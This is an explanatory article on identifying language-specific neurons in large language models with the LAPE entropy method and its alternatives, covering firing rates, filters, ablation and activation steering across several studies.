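# Finding concept-specific neurons in language models from activation statistics: LAPE and its alternatives

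## What a neuron is and what makes one specific to a concept

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In each layer, an attention part moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward part processes each token separately. The model's neurons are the hidden units of the feed-forward parts, and each neuron produces one number per token, called its activation. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, count about 352,000 neurons in LLaMA-2 7B, a fairly small model from Meta.

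Some neurons have high activations mainly on French text, and others mainly on one topic or one kind of answer. Researchers find them by running labelled texts through a model, recording the activations and comparing them across labels. They hope to learn which parts of the model handle a language or a behaviour, and perhaps to change how the model handles it by adjusting a few neurons. The best-known method is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang and colleagues introduced. Other methods often pick different neurons from those LAPE picks.

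The search goes back to 2017, when Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable, and fixing that unit's value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews to match. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied the transformer BERT and reported finding about four "knowledge neurons" for each fact, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) later challenged that account. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, identified "skill neurons", whose activations predict the right answer in a classification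 task. In 2024, Tang and colleagues identified neurons specific to individual languages, as did Kojima, Okimura and colleagues in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*.

### One token through a feed-forward layer

Partway through its layers, a language model represents each token, such as the French word "chat", as a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. Each part of the model reads this vector and adds its result to it. A normalisation step rescales the vector to produce x, which the feed-forward layer reads.

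In the plain form of the layer, each neuron has two weight vectors, one for reading and one for writing. The neuron takes the dot product of x with its reading vector w_in, which measures how far x points in that direction. It passes the result through an activation function. The classic choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output of that function is the activation, and the layer adds the writing vector w_out, multiplied by the activation, to the residual stream:

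activation = ReLU(w_in · x)

contribution = activation × w_out

With ReLU, a neuron is "on" when its activation is above zero, and it then adds a positive multiple of w_out to the running state. Otherwise its activation is zero, so it is "off" and adds nothing.

Llama-type models use a gated form, which Shazeer (2020) tested in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. Here each neuron has two reading vectors, w_gate and w_in, and the calculation has two branches that meet:

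gate activation a = SiLU(w_gate · x)

second branch u = w_in · x

product z = a × u

contribution = z × w_out

The extra branch gives each layer three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of hidden units by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the comparison fair. The gated layers predicted missing text slightly better, though Shazeer offered no explanation for this. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) lists Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo among the models that use the design.

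SiLU, also known as Swish, multiplies its input v by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with v: SiLU(v) = v / (1 + e^(−v)). It returns roughly v for large positive inputs and almost zero for large negative ones. In between, it dips below zero, reaching a minimum of about −0.28 at an input of about −1.28 (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017, *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*). The second branch can magnify this small dip. The following invented values are for one neuron on four tokens.

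| Token | w_gate · x | Gate activation a | Second branch u | Product z | Effect on the running state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.76 | 1.5 | 2.64 | adds w_out |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.76 | −1.5 | −2.64 | subtracts w_out |
| 3 | −1.0 | −0.27 | −3.0 | 0.81 | adds w_out, more weakly |
| 4 | −6.0 | −0.01 | 1.5 | −0.02 | almost none |

Most studies of language neurons record the gate activation a, and Tang and colleagues count a neuron as activated when a exceeds zero. By that rule the neuron is active on tokens 1 and 2, where it has opposite effects, and inactive on token 3, where it pushes in the same direction as on token 1. The zero threshold is therefore a convention. It does indicate the sign of the gate's input, because SiLU preserves sign, so a is positive exactly when w_gate · x is. But unlike with ReLU, a neuron below zero can still affect the output, and Gerstner and Schütze found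 neurons in real models for which the weakly negative range clearly matters.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) says that researchers tend to record a because it has a "clean above-zero criterion", and notes that z is the quantity with the causal effect. Pooled over neurons and seven languages, a was positive about 25% of the time and z about 50%. A selector that works well on one can do much worse on the other.

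Papers define "neuron" differently. Kojima and colleagues count 1,359,872 neurons in LLaMA-2 7B, almost four times the figure of Tang and colleagues, which is consistent with counting every output of every weight matrix in each layer, including attention. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) use the word for one of the 768 coordinates of BERT's word representations. "Under 1% of neurons" can therefore mean quite different things in two papers. Some critics doubt that single neurons are a good unit of analysis, since a concept may correspond to a combination of many neurons.

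### Firing rates, labels and selectors

A neuron's firing rate is the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero. Researchers compute it for each label, the class they assign to an input, such as French, Egyptian culture or hallucinated answer. Tang and colleagues computed it from 100 million Wikipedia tokens per language. The rates form a table with one row per neuron and one column per label. Four invented rows show the difficulties.

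| Neuron | English | French | Japanese | Selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.71 |

A selector is a rule that turns such a table into a list of neurons. The last column adapts an index from *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), a study of image classifiers. The index is the difference between a unit's average activity for its strongest class and its average for all other classes, divided by the sum of the two averages. It is 0 if the unit is equally active for all classes and 1 if it is active for only one. The table uses firing rates instead of average activity.

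A selector that keeps the two neurons with the highest index returns A and D. If it instead ranks them by the difference between French and the average of the other languages, it returns A and C. Neuron D fires on only six in a thousand French tokens, so its high index is based on very little activity, and researchers have to decide whether to count such a neuron as specific to French.

### Four things "specific" can mean

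A paper that calls neuron A "French-specific" may be making any of four claims.

**It responds more to French.** Its firing rate or average activation is higher on French than on other text. This is the weakest claim, and all four neurons in the table satisfy it, though B only barely does.

**It responds only to French.** Testing a finite set of labels can't fully establish this. Neuron A appears to respond only to French among the example's three languages, but it might fire just as readily on Catalan, which wasn't tested.

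**It predicts French.** Someone who sees only the neuron's activation can tell whether the text is French. The difference in response need not be large. Neuron C's activation on a single token is weak evidence of the language, but its average over a few hundred tokens could separate French from English quite well. A neuron can also predict a language by activating less than usual on it. Wang and colleagues accept neurons that predict a label in this way. For each language, Kojima and colleagues rank neurons by how well their high outputs indicate it, then keep the top 1,000 and the bottom 1,000.

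**It is needed for French.** The model handles French worse without it. Only an intervention on the model can test this.

The sentiment neuron shows that a unit can predict a concept well without being needed to predict it. A threshold on that one unit classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units, and Radford and colleagues concluded that the unit held almost all the sentiment information. *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) reports that removing the unit from the classifier's inputs changed accuracy on a standard set of film-review sentences from 91.76% to 91.87%. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most of these beat the sentiment neuron alone. The sentiment information was therefore spread across many units, one of which happened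 to carry a compact copy. However, they did not remove the unit from the running language model, so their result doesn't show how much the model's own writing depended on it.

How strongly a neuron responds to a concept doesn't reliably show whether the model needs it either. Morcos and colleagues measured the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from disabling it in image classifiers. It was 0.095 on handwritten digits and −0.428 on small photographs, so the more selective units tended to matter less on the photographs. Dai and colleagues compared two ways of choosing neurons for a fact in BERT. Setting neurons to zero cut the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29.03% when the neurons were chosen by their estimated contribution to that answer, and by 1.47% when they were chosen by size of activation.

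How well a neuron predicts a concept is still related to how much the model relies on it. Wang and colleagues found that adding noise to their most predictive neurons hurt the task much more than adding noise to random ones. Antverg and Belinkov compared several rankings of neurons and concluded that the information neurons encode overlaps with the information a model uses, but is not the same. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), also separates methods that find where a concept is encoded from methods that test its importance to the model.

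### Testing need: ablation and its measures

Ablation means disabling chosen neurons while the model runs, usually by setting their activations to zero, and observing what gets worse. In a gated layer, setting the gate activation to zero makes the product zero, so the neuron contributes nothing.

However, zero may be an unusual value for the neuron, for example if its gate activation is normally around −0.2. Mean replacement keeps the value within the neuron's ordinary range by substituting its average on other inputs. For a French neuron, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* uses the average over the other languages. Zeroing tests how the model does without the neuron's contribution, while mean replacement tests how it does when the neuron stops distinguishing French from the other languages. The choice can affect the result. Morcos and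 colleagues found that mean replacement was more damaging than zeroing in their image networks.

To measure the damage, most studies of language neurons use perplexity. The model reads a text and assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

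A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, and lower is better. Some papers instead report the average negative log-likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. A rise of 0.69 in that value means that perplexity has doubled. Perplexities of different languages are not directly comparable, so the relevant comparison is between the same model's perplexity on the same text before and after ablation.

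Disabling enough neurons of any kind harms a model, so a rise in French perplexity alone doesn't show that the disabled neurons are specific to French. Tang and colleagues therefore disable the neurons of one language at a time and measure the change in every language. When the French neurons are off, the on-target damage is how much the model worsens on French, and the off-target damage is how much it worsens on the other languages. If French log-likelihood worsens by 0.6 and that of the other languages by 0.02 on average, the ratio of on-target to off-target damage is 30. When the off-target damage is close to zero, even slight on-target damage gives a very large ratio, so both numbers need to be reported with it. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons as a control shows how much damage to expect from ablation itself.

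A harmless ablation is hard to interpret, because other neurons may hold the same information and compensate for the missing one. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) raise this redundancy problem in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They add that ablating a unit only tests a network that was trained with the unit in place, so it cannot show whether a network trained without it would have performed just as well. A damaging ablation shows that the model relied on those neurons for French, but ablating a different set, chosen by a different selector, might do as much harm.

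## How LAPE scores and selects neurons

LAPE turns each neuron's firing rates into a single number, which is low when most of its firing happens on one or two languages. Tang and colleagues keep the neurons with the lowest numbers, leaving out those that hardly fire. The method needs only plain text in each language and one run of the model over it. In *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025) chose LAPE for twelve languages with little data because the alternatives require translated sentence pairs, extra training or compute-heavy ablations.

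### From firing rates to entropy

Tang and colleagues measured firing rates in LLaMA-2 on Wikipedia text in English, Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. They then scaled each neuron's rates p_k, one for each language k, so that they add up to one, and took the entropy of the result:

q_k = p_k / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_L)

LAPE = − Σ q_k × ln q_k

Here L is the number of languages. Suppose we collect every token on which a neuron fires, from equal amounts of text in each language, and draw one at random. The scaled rate q_k is the probability that this token comes from language k, and the entropy measures how uncertain its language is. The entropy is 0 if the neuron fires on only one language, and it reaches its maximum, ln L, if the neuron fires equally often on all of them. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of languages, much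 as perplexity gives an effective number of next tokens.

The neurons in the following table are invented. With four languages, the highest possible score is ln 4, or about 1.39. The last column lists the languages on which each neuron's rate exceeds 0.515, the threshold Tang and colleagues used for LLaMA-2 70B.

| Neuron | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Japanese | LAPE | Languages above 0.515 |
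|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.82 | French |
| F | 0.006 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.82 | none |
| G | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.34 | French |
| H | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.78 | French, Spanish |
| I | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| J | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.19 | Spanish, Vietnamese, Japanese |

Neuron E's rates add up to 0.80, so its scaled rates are 0.75, 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0.125. These contribute 0.22, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.26 to the entropy, for a total of 0.82, or an effective 2.3 languages. The entropy is this high because the three languages other than French together account for a quarter of the neuron's firing, even though it fires twelve times as often on French as on Spanish.

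Neuron H scores slightly lower than E, although H doesn't distinguish French from Spanish at all. A neuron can get a low LAPE score if its activation is concentrated on a few languages rather than just one.

### The activity filter and the final cut

Neuron F's rates are a hundred times smaller than neuron E's, but both have the same score because the scaling removes the overall level of activity. A model may contain many neurons that rarely activate, and some of them will score low by chance.

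Tang and colleagues filter out neurons that don't fire often enough in any language. They pool the firing rates of all neurons on all languages and use the 95th percentile as the threshold. In LLaMA-2 70B this threshold is 0.515, so a neuron has to fire on more than half of the tokens of at least one language. They then select the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE scores across the whole model.

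Tang and colleagues assign a selected neuron to every language on which its rate exceeds the same threshold, so H would count as both a French and a Spanish neuron. They selected about 23,000 neurons in LLaMA-2 70B. The counts for the seven languages add up to about 34,500, so the average selected neuron belongs to 1.5 languages. Chinese and Japanese, which share some characters, have about 25% of their neurons in common.

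The strictness of the filter depends on the number of languages. LLaMA-2 70B has 2.29 million neurons, so seven languages give about 16 million rates, of which about 800,000 (5%) exceed the threshold. The share of neurons that pass can range from 5%, if the same neurons have high rates on all seven languages, to 35%, if each passing neuron has a high rate on just one. The final selection of 1% of neurons is therefore between a thirty-fifth and a fifth of those that pass. With 20 or more languages, all neurons could in principle pass.

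Tang and colleagues describe the 1% cut before the filter, but their neuron count suggests that they filtered first. They selected 23,000 neurons, which is a full 1% of 2.29 million. If they had made the cut first, the filter would then have removed neurons like F, leaving fewer than 1%. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) and *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) both state explicitly that the filter comes first.

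The order of filtering and cutting affects only how many neurons remain. Either way, they are the lowest-scoring neurons that pass the filter. Suppose a model has 100,000 neurons, and 900 of the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones are almost silent and fail the filter. Cutting to the lowest 1% first and then filtering leaves 100 neurons. Filtering first and then taking 1,000 keeps the same 100 and adds the 900 active neurons with the next-lowest scores. Two papers that both report using "the lowest 1%" can therefore differ tenfold in how many neurons they disable.

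### What the score depends on and what it misses

A neuron's LAPE score depends on which languages are compared. If a researcher adds Catalan to the four languages in the table and neuron E fires on 55% of Catalan tokens, E's score rises from 0.82 to 1.16, although the neuron itself hasn't changed. With only one language, every neuron that fires would score 0. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence.

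This matters for the languages that Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues compared: Maltese, Afrikaans, Icelandic, Welsh, Macedonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Slovenian, Slovak, Estonian, Georgian and Nepali. In Llama 3.1 8B, they assigned 6,020 neurons to Welsh and 1,150 to Georgian. The comparison included neither English nor Dutch, so a "Welsh" neuron might fire just as often on English, and an "Afrikaans" neuron might also fire on Dutch. These neurons may still be useful for the study's purpose, improving the model's Welsh or Afrikaans by training a small part of it. But the selection doesn't establish that they are specific to either language beyond the twelve compared.

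The set of labels may also affect where in the model the selected neurons are. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues compared 21 human languages in Llama 3.1 8B and found most of the selected neurons in layers 17 to 28, with few in the early layers. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to the same model with eleven programming languages and English. They found most of the selected neurons in the first five layers and a smaller group in layers 18 to 22. The two studies also used different text and kept different numbers of neurons, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. For LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 neurons in the second layer, around 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four layers.

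LAPE selects a fixed percentage of neurons, the lowest-scoring 1%, so it returns neurons even if none are specific to a language. If French Wikipedia were split at random into seven parts and each part were treated as a language, every neuron would fire at nearly the same rate on all seven. LAPE would still return about 3,500 of the 352,000 neurons in LLaMA-2 7B. Their scores would all be close to the maximum of 1.95, which would make the problem obvious, but a list of the neurons without their scores would not reveal it. Kargaran and colleagues found a milder form of this problem with real data. LAPE selected neurons for C# and Java, but disabling them harmed performance on those two languages only slightly more than on others.

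LAPE gives a high score to a neuron that fires often on every language, even if it fires much more often on one of them. Neuron G fires on 95% of French tokens and on half of the tokens in each of the other three languages. Its score is 1.34, close to the maximum. Even if G fired on every French token, its score would only fall to 1.33. Tang and colleagues compared LAPE with a simpler rule, which keeps any neuron that fires on more than 95% of a language's tokens. That rule would keep G if its rate on French were slightly higher, but it would also keep a neuron that fires on almost every token of every language.

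Neuron J fires on most tokens of three languages but on few French ones. When it doesn't fire, that is good evidence that a text is French, but its score of 1.19 makes LAPE unlikely to select it. If LAPE did select it, it would assign the neuron to every language except French. LAPE also counts only whether an activation is above zero, so a neuron whose activation is weakly positive on Spanish and strongly positive on French can have the same firing rate on both. Differences among negative activations are ignored too.

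**Rare but exclusive neurons.** Neuron I fires on 5% of French tokens and never on the other languages, as a neuron that responds to one French verb ending might. It gets the lowest possible score, 0, but fails the activity filter. Since the filter's threshold is above one half, LAPE mostly finds neurons that stay active through much of a text in their language. It leaves out neurons that respond to particular words or constructions, even if those occur in only one language. LAPE could miss more neurons for other kinds of concept. For instance, a hallucinated answer may differ from a correct one in only a few tokens, such as a name or a date.

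With only two labels, such as hallucinated and correct answers, the entropy depends only on the ratio of the two firing rates. A neuron with rates of 0.60 and 0.30 scores 0.64, against a maximum of 0.69, and so does one with rates of 0.006 and 0.003. Ranking neurons by LAPE therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how many times more often they fire on one label than on the other, and almost everything else about the selection depends on the filter.

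### How implementations differ

Later studies change several parts of the procedure. The table compares four that apply the LAPE formula itself to neurons.

| Study | Text for each language | Languages | Neurons kept | Assignment to languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 100 million Wikipedia tokens | 7 (6 for the model BLOOM) | lowest 1% | every language with a rate above the 95th percentile |
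| Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues | 500 MB of web text and Wikipedia | 21 | lowest 1% to 5% | every language with a rate above the 95th percentile |
| Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues | 100 MB of web text | 12 | lowest 5% | every language with a rate at or above the 95th percentile |
| Kargaran and colleagues | up to 50,000 code files or Wikipedia articles | 12 (11 of them programming languages) | about 400 per language at the default settings | the same number for each language |

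Moving from 1% to 5% makes the selection five times larger and admits neurons with higher scores. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues varied the percentage when they tried to make Llama 3.1 answer in a chosen language, and the larger selections worked better. This is a sensible way to choose a percentage for practical use, but it doesn't show where language-specific neurons end and ordinary ones begin.

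Kargaran and colleagues call LAPE "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds". With the default settings, the 95th percentile was 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B, not far from the 0.515 that Tang and colleagues found for LLaMA-2 70B. Their main objection was that the default cut gives each language a different number of neurons. In LLaMA-2 70B, for example, Tang and colleagues assigned 836 neurons to English and 6,154 to Spanish. If disabling the Spanish neurons does more damage, this may be partly because there are seven times as many of them. Kargaran and colleagues therefore selected the same number of neurons for each language, using the average across languages. This makes ablations easier to compare, but it means including less selective neurons for languages that have few selective ones.

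Some papers also change what qualifies a neuron as specific. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) requires both low entropy and a dominant language. Read strictly, this rule would exclude neuron H, which the original method would assign to both French and Spanish. *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* (2024) applies no thresholds because it uses LAPE scores to study broad trends, not to select neurons. Without a filter, a nearly silent neuron like F counts as much as E in any average of the scores.

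The threshold may need replacing when researchers apply LAPE to something other than neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) scored the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features. Each feature is inactive on most tokens, and the 95th percentile of the firing rates was only 0.0007, so the usual filter excluded almost nothing. They instead required a feature to be active, in at least one language, on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples. They also assigned each feature to every language in which its firing rate was at least half its highest rate. Under this rule, neuron G would belong to all four languages in the table, because its lowest rate, 0.50, is more than half its highest, 0.95, whereas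 the original rule would assign it only to French.

*Neural FOXP2* (2026) notes that LAPE is also sensitive to the definition of "active". In a gated model, counting a neuron as active when the product z is positive, instead of when the gate activation is positive, would bring the average firing rate close to one half. A neuron that fires on about half of the tokens in every language has almost the maximum entropy, so this change could hide much of the difference between languages.

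### Adding activity to the score

Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs’ Multilingual Capabilities?*, object to dividing neurons into only two groups, language-specific and general. Some neurons fire often on several languages but not on all of them. In a comparison of ten languages, a neuron that fires equally on four and never on the other six has an entropy of 1.39. This is well below the maximum of 2.30, but LAPE still ranks it behind any neuron that fires on only three. To give such neurons a better chance, Zhang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the neuron's highest firing rate from its entropy:

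score = LAPE − λ × (highest p_k)

A lower score is again better, and a larger λ gives more weight to activity. They select the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, then count the number of languages, N, on which each neuron's rate exceeds a threshold set at the top 5% of all rates. A neuron is language-specific if N = 1, language-related if it exceeds the threshold on several but not all languages, and general if it does so on all of them. "Language-specific" is a narrower term here than in the work of Tang and colleagues, who also use it for neurons that several languages share.

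The new term's effect depends on λ. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper (2025) set λ to 0.04, kept the lowest 5% and used a fixed threshold of 0.5. A firing rate can't exceed 1, so with this λ the new term can lower a score by at most 0.04. In the earlier example, E's score falls from 0.82 to 0.80, F's stays at 0.82 and G's falls from 1.34 to 1.30. The term only slightly separates E from the almost silent F, and it hardly helps G. For G to rank ahead of E, λ would have to be about 1.5. If the first version found more shared neurons than LAPE does, the wider 5% cut probably contributed more than the new term.

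In the published version, Zhang and colleagues set λ automatically so that the selection excludes neurons with high rates on all ten languages, which they want to keep in the general group. This prevents λ from growing too large, since a large weight on activity would favour neurons that fire on nearly everything. The classification still depends on a sharp threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a neuron with rates of 0.95, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.49 would be language-specific if selected, while one with rates of 0.95, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.51 would be general.

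Zhang and colleagues also used different text. Because they were interested in reasoning, they measured firing rates on answers to maths problems in ten languages, using two models trained for multilingual maths. When they repeated the selection on a second set of problems, 80.7% of the language-specific neurons and 92.3% of the language-related ones overlapped with the first selection. The method is therefore fairly stable across sets of maths problems, but this doesn't show that it would select the same neurons on Wikipedia text.

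The separate groups help to interpret the low count for English. Tang and colleagues found far fewer neurons for English than for other languages, and suggested that a model trained mainly on English needs fewer neurons specific to it. Zhang and colleagues also found few, with 46 language-specific and 603 language-related neurons for English, against averages of 613 and 2,006 for the other languages. They propose that English has many neurons but shares them with almost all other languages, so the method classes them as general. A low count under LAPE is compatible with both explanations, because the score measures how unevenly a neuron fires across languages, not how much the model relies on it for a particular language.

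## What happens when LAPE's language neurons are switched off, raised or trained

A low LAPE score means only that a neuron fires mostly on a few languages. To find out what such neurons do, researchers observe the model after setting the neurons' activations to zero, raising them to a level typical of some language, or training the neurons' weights on new text. Tang and colleagues tried the first two in 2024, and most later studies repeat or extend their experiments.

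### Switching the neurons off

Tang and colleagues disabled the neurons of one language at a time in LLaMA-2 7B and measured the change in perplexity for all seven languages. They used a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language, all from after September 2022 so that the model couldn't have seen it in training. When they disabled the neurons LAPE had found for a language, the large increases in perplexity were mainly in that language, and most others barely changed. Chinese and Japanese were an exception, since disabling the neurons of either one also raised perplexity in the other.

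They repeated the test with four other ways of choosing 1% of the neurons or parameters:

- **Firing rate alone:** keep neurons that fire on more than 95% of a language's tokens.
- **Entropy of the mean activation:** use the LAPE formula with average activations in place of firing rates.
- **Parameter change:** train a separate copy of the model on 52,000 instructions in each language, then keep the parameters that change little for one or two languages and a lot for the others.
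- **Random choice.**

The entropy of the mean activation gave a less clean grid. For example, disabling the Indonesian neurons it selected also damaged Spanish. The other three methods showed no clear pattern by language. This is a good result for LAPE, but the methods it was compared with were weak. The firing-rate rule, for example, doesn't compare languages. LAPE does less well against some selectors in later comparisons.

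The diagonal pattern also appeared in larger LLaMA-2 models and in BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2. When Tang and colleagues disabled more and more French neurons, perplexity rose steeply on French and noticeably on Spanish, with limited effects on other languages.

LLaMA-2 70B then answered open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. Disabling the Chinese neurons, about 0.2% of the model's total, lowered the Chinese score from 4.30 to 2.46, while disabling random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. The first row of the table gives the unmodified model's scores, and the other rows give the changes from those scores.

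| Neurons disabled | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (score) | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 | 2.86 |
| Random | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.63 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| French | −0.61 | −1.69 | −1.22 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.10 |
| Spanish | −0.79 | −1.62 | −1.50 | −0.56 | −0.82 | −0.30 |
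| Vietnamese | −0.37 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.12 |
| Indonesian | −0.63 | −1.09 | −0.84 | −0.49 | −1.32 | −0.06 |
| Japanese | −1.09 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.79 | −1.02 |

Each language's score fell most when its own neurons were disabled, except that disabling either the Chinese or the Japanese neurons lowered the Chinese score considerably. But disabling one language's neurons hurt other languages much more than the perplexity grid suggests. Disabling the Spanish neurons lowered the French score by 1.62 points and the Spanish score by 1.50. Disabling the Vietnamese neurons hurt French and Spanish slightly more than Vietnamese. Random ablation never changed a score by more than 0.26, so most of this damage is probably not noise.

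The difference may arise because perplexity is measured on correct text, whereas a model writing an answer has to continue from its own mistakes. In one example, the model was asked a question in Simplified Chinese with its Chinese neurons switched off, and it answered in a mixture of Traditional characters and English.

### How many neurons there are, and where

LLaMA-2 70B has 836 English neurons and between 4,980 and 6,154 for each of the other six languages, although English made up 89.7% of its training text and Indonesian only 0.03%. The gap is smaller for some languages in BLOOM 7B, whose training text was about a third English. Tang and colleagues' layer counts for BLOOM add up to 445 neurons for English, 551 for Vietnamese and 653 for Chinese, but more than 2,800 for Indonesian.

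To explain why the language neurons in LLaMA-2 cluster in the first and last few layers, Tang and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of the same question in different languages. The representations quickly became more similar in the early layers, stayed close in the middle and diverged again in the last layers. Tang and colleagues infer that early layers convert each language into a shared form and late layers convert the result back into the words of a particular language.

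Not all language models have the early cluster. In BLOOM 7B, which has thirty layers, LAPE selected no neurons in the first four and very few in the first twenty. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues found the late concentration in Llama 3.1, Mistral Nemo and Aya Expanse.

### Raising the neurons to change the output language

LLaMA-2 often replies in English to a question in another language. Tang and colleagues raised the activations of the neurons for the question's language to their average on that language. The share of replies in the right language rose from 0.40 to 0.99 for Indonesian, from 0.60 to 0.97 for Vietnamese and from 0.73 to 0.90 for French.

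Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues set a harder task, in which the model had to answer in a different language from the question without being told to. They asked Llama 3.1 8B six simple questions, such as "How are you today?", in 21 languages, and used a classifier to identify the language of each answer. They compared three ways of raising the activations of the target language's neurons. The first adds each neuron's average activation on the target language to its current activation. The second replaces the current activation with that average. The third adds the difference between the neuron's average on the target language and its average on the other twenty. The table gives the success rates with the 5% selection.

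| Change to the target language's neurons | Raising alone | Raising, with the question's language set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Add the average | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Add the difference between averages | 37.5% | 51.2% |
| Replace with the average | 32.8% | 42.8% |

Adding to a neuron's activation probably works better than replacing it because the activation can still vary from token to token. The model switched fairly reliably to Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German, but less consistently to languages that were probably rarer in its training text.

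Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues also disabled the neurons of several major languages in turn, to see which language the model would use instead. With the English neurons disabled, Llama 3.1 answered some English questions in Spanish, French or Russian. With the neurons of more European languages disabled, it shifted towards Arabic, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. It still gave some answers in English throughout.

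Setting the neurons to zero wasn't enough to produce this effect, so the experiment set them to −1 in Llama 3.1 and −2.5 in Mistral Nemo. Both values are below the SiLU function's minimum, so a neuron can't reach them on its own. An activation of −1 reverses the neuron's usual contribution instead of removing it. The experiment therefore shows that reversing the English neurons' contribution drives the model away from English, but not that the model needs those neurons to write English.

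In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) raised the activations of neurons for 18 languages in models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their most effective setting replaced a neuron's activation with its highest average over any sentence in the target language. They then gave three of the models incomplete factual sentences and compared the probabilities of the answer in two languages. Raising the target language's neurons shifted probability towards the target-language answer in 92% of cases on average.

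This number is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure counts any shift in the right direction, however small. When Rahmanisa and colleagues set the English neurons to zero, between 84% and 100% of Indonesian sentences, depending on the model, also shifted towards the English answer. If the neurons simply promoted English, setting them to zero should have shifted the sentences away from it.

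### Effects on tasks in other languages

A model that has learned a task in English usually does worse on it in Hindi or Urdu. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing language neurons could narrow this gap. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on two tasks in English and tested them in other languages. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, it answers a question by quoting from a given passage. During testing, they replaced the activations of the target language's neurons with various fixed values. The table shows some of the results for LAPE neurons in Llama 3.1.

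| Task and language | Unmodified | Language's average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.4 |
| XNLI, Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 68.5 |
| XQuAD, Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 32 |
| XQuAD, Hindi | 38 | 40 | 23 |
| XQuAD, Chinese | 56 | 10 | 33 |

*XNLI scores are percentages of correct answers. XQuAD scores are percentages of answers that match the reference exactly.*

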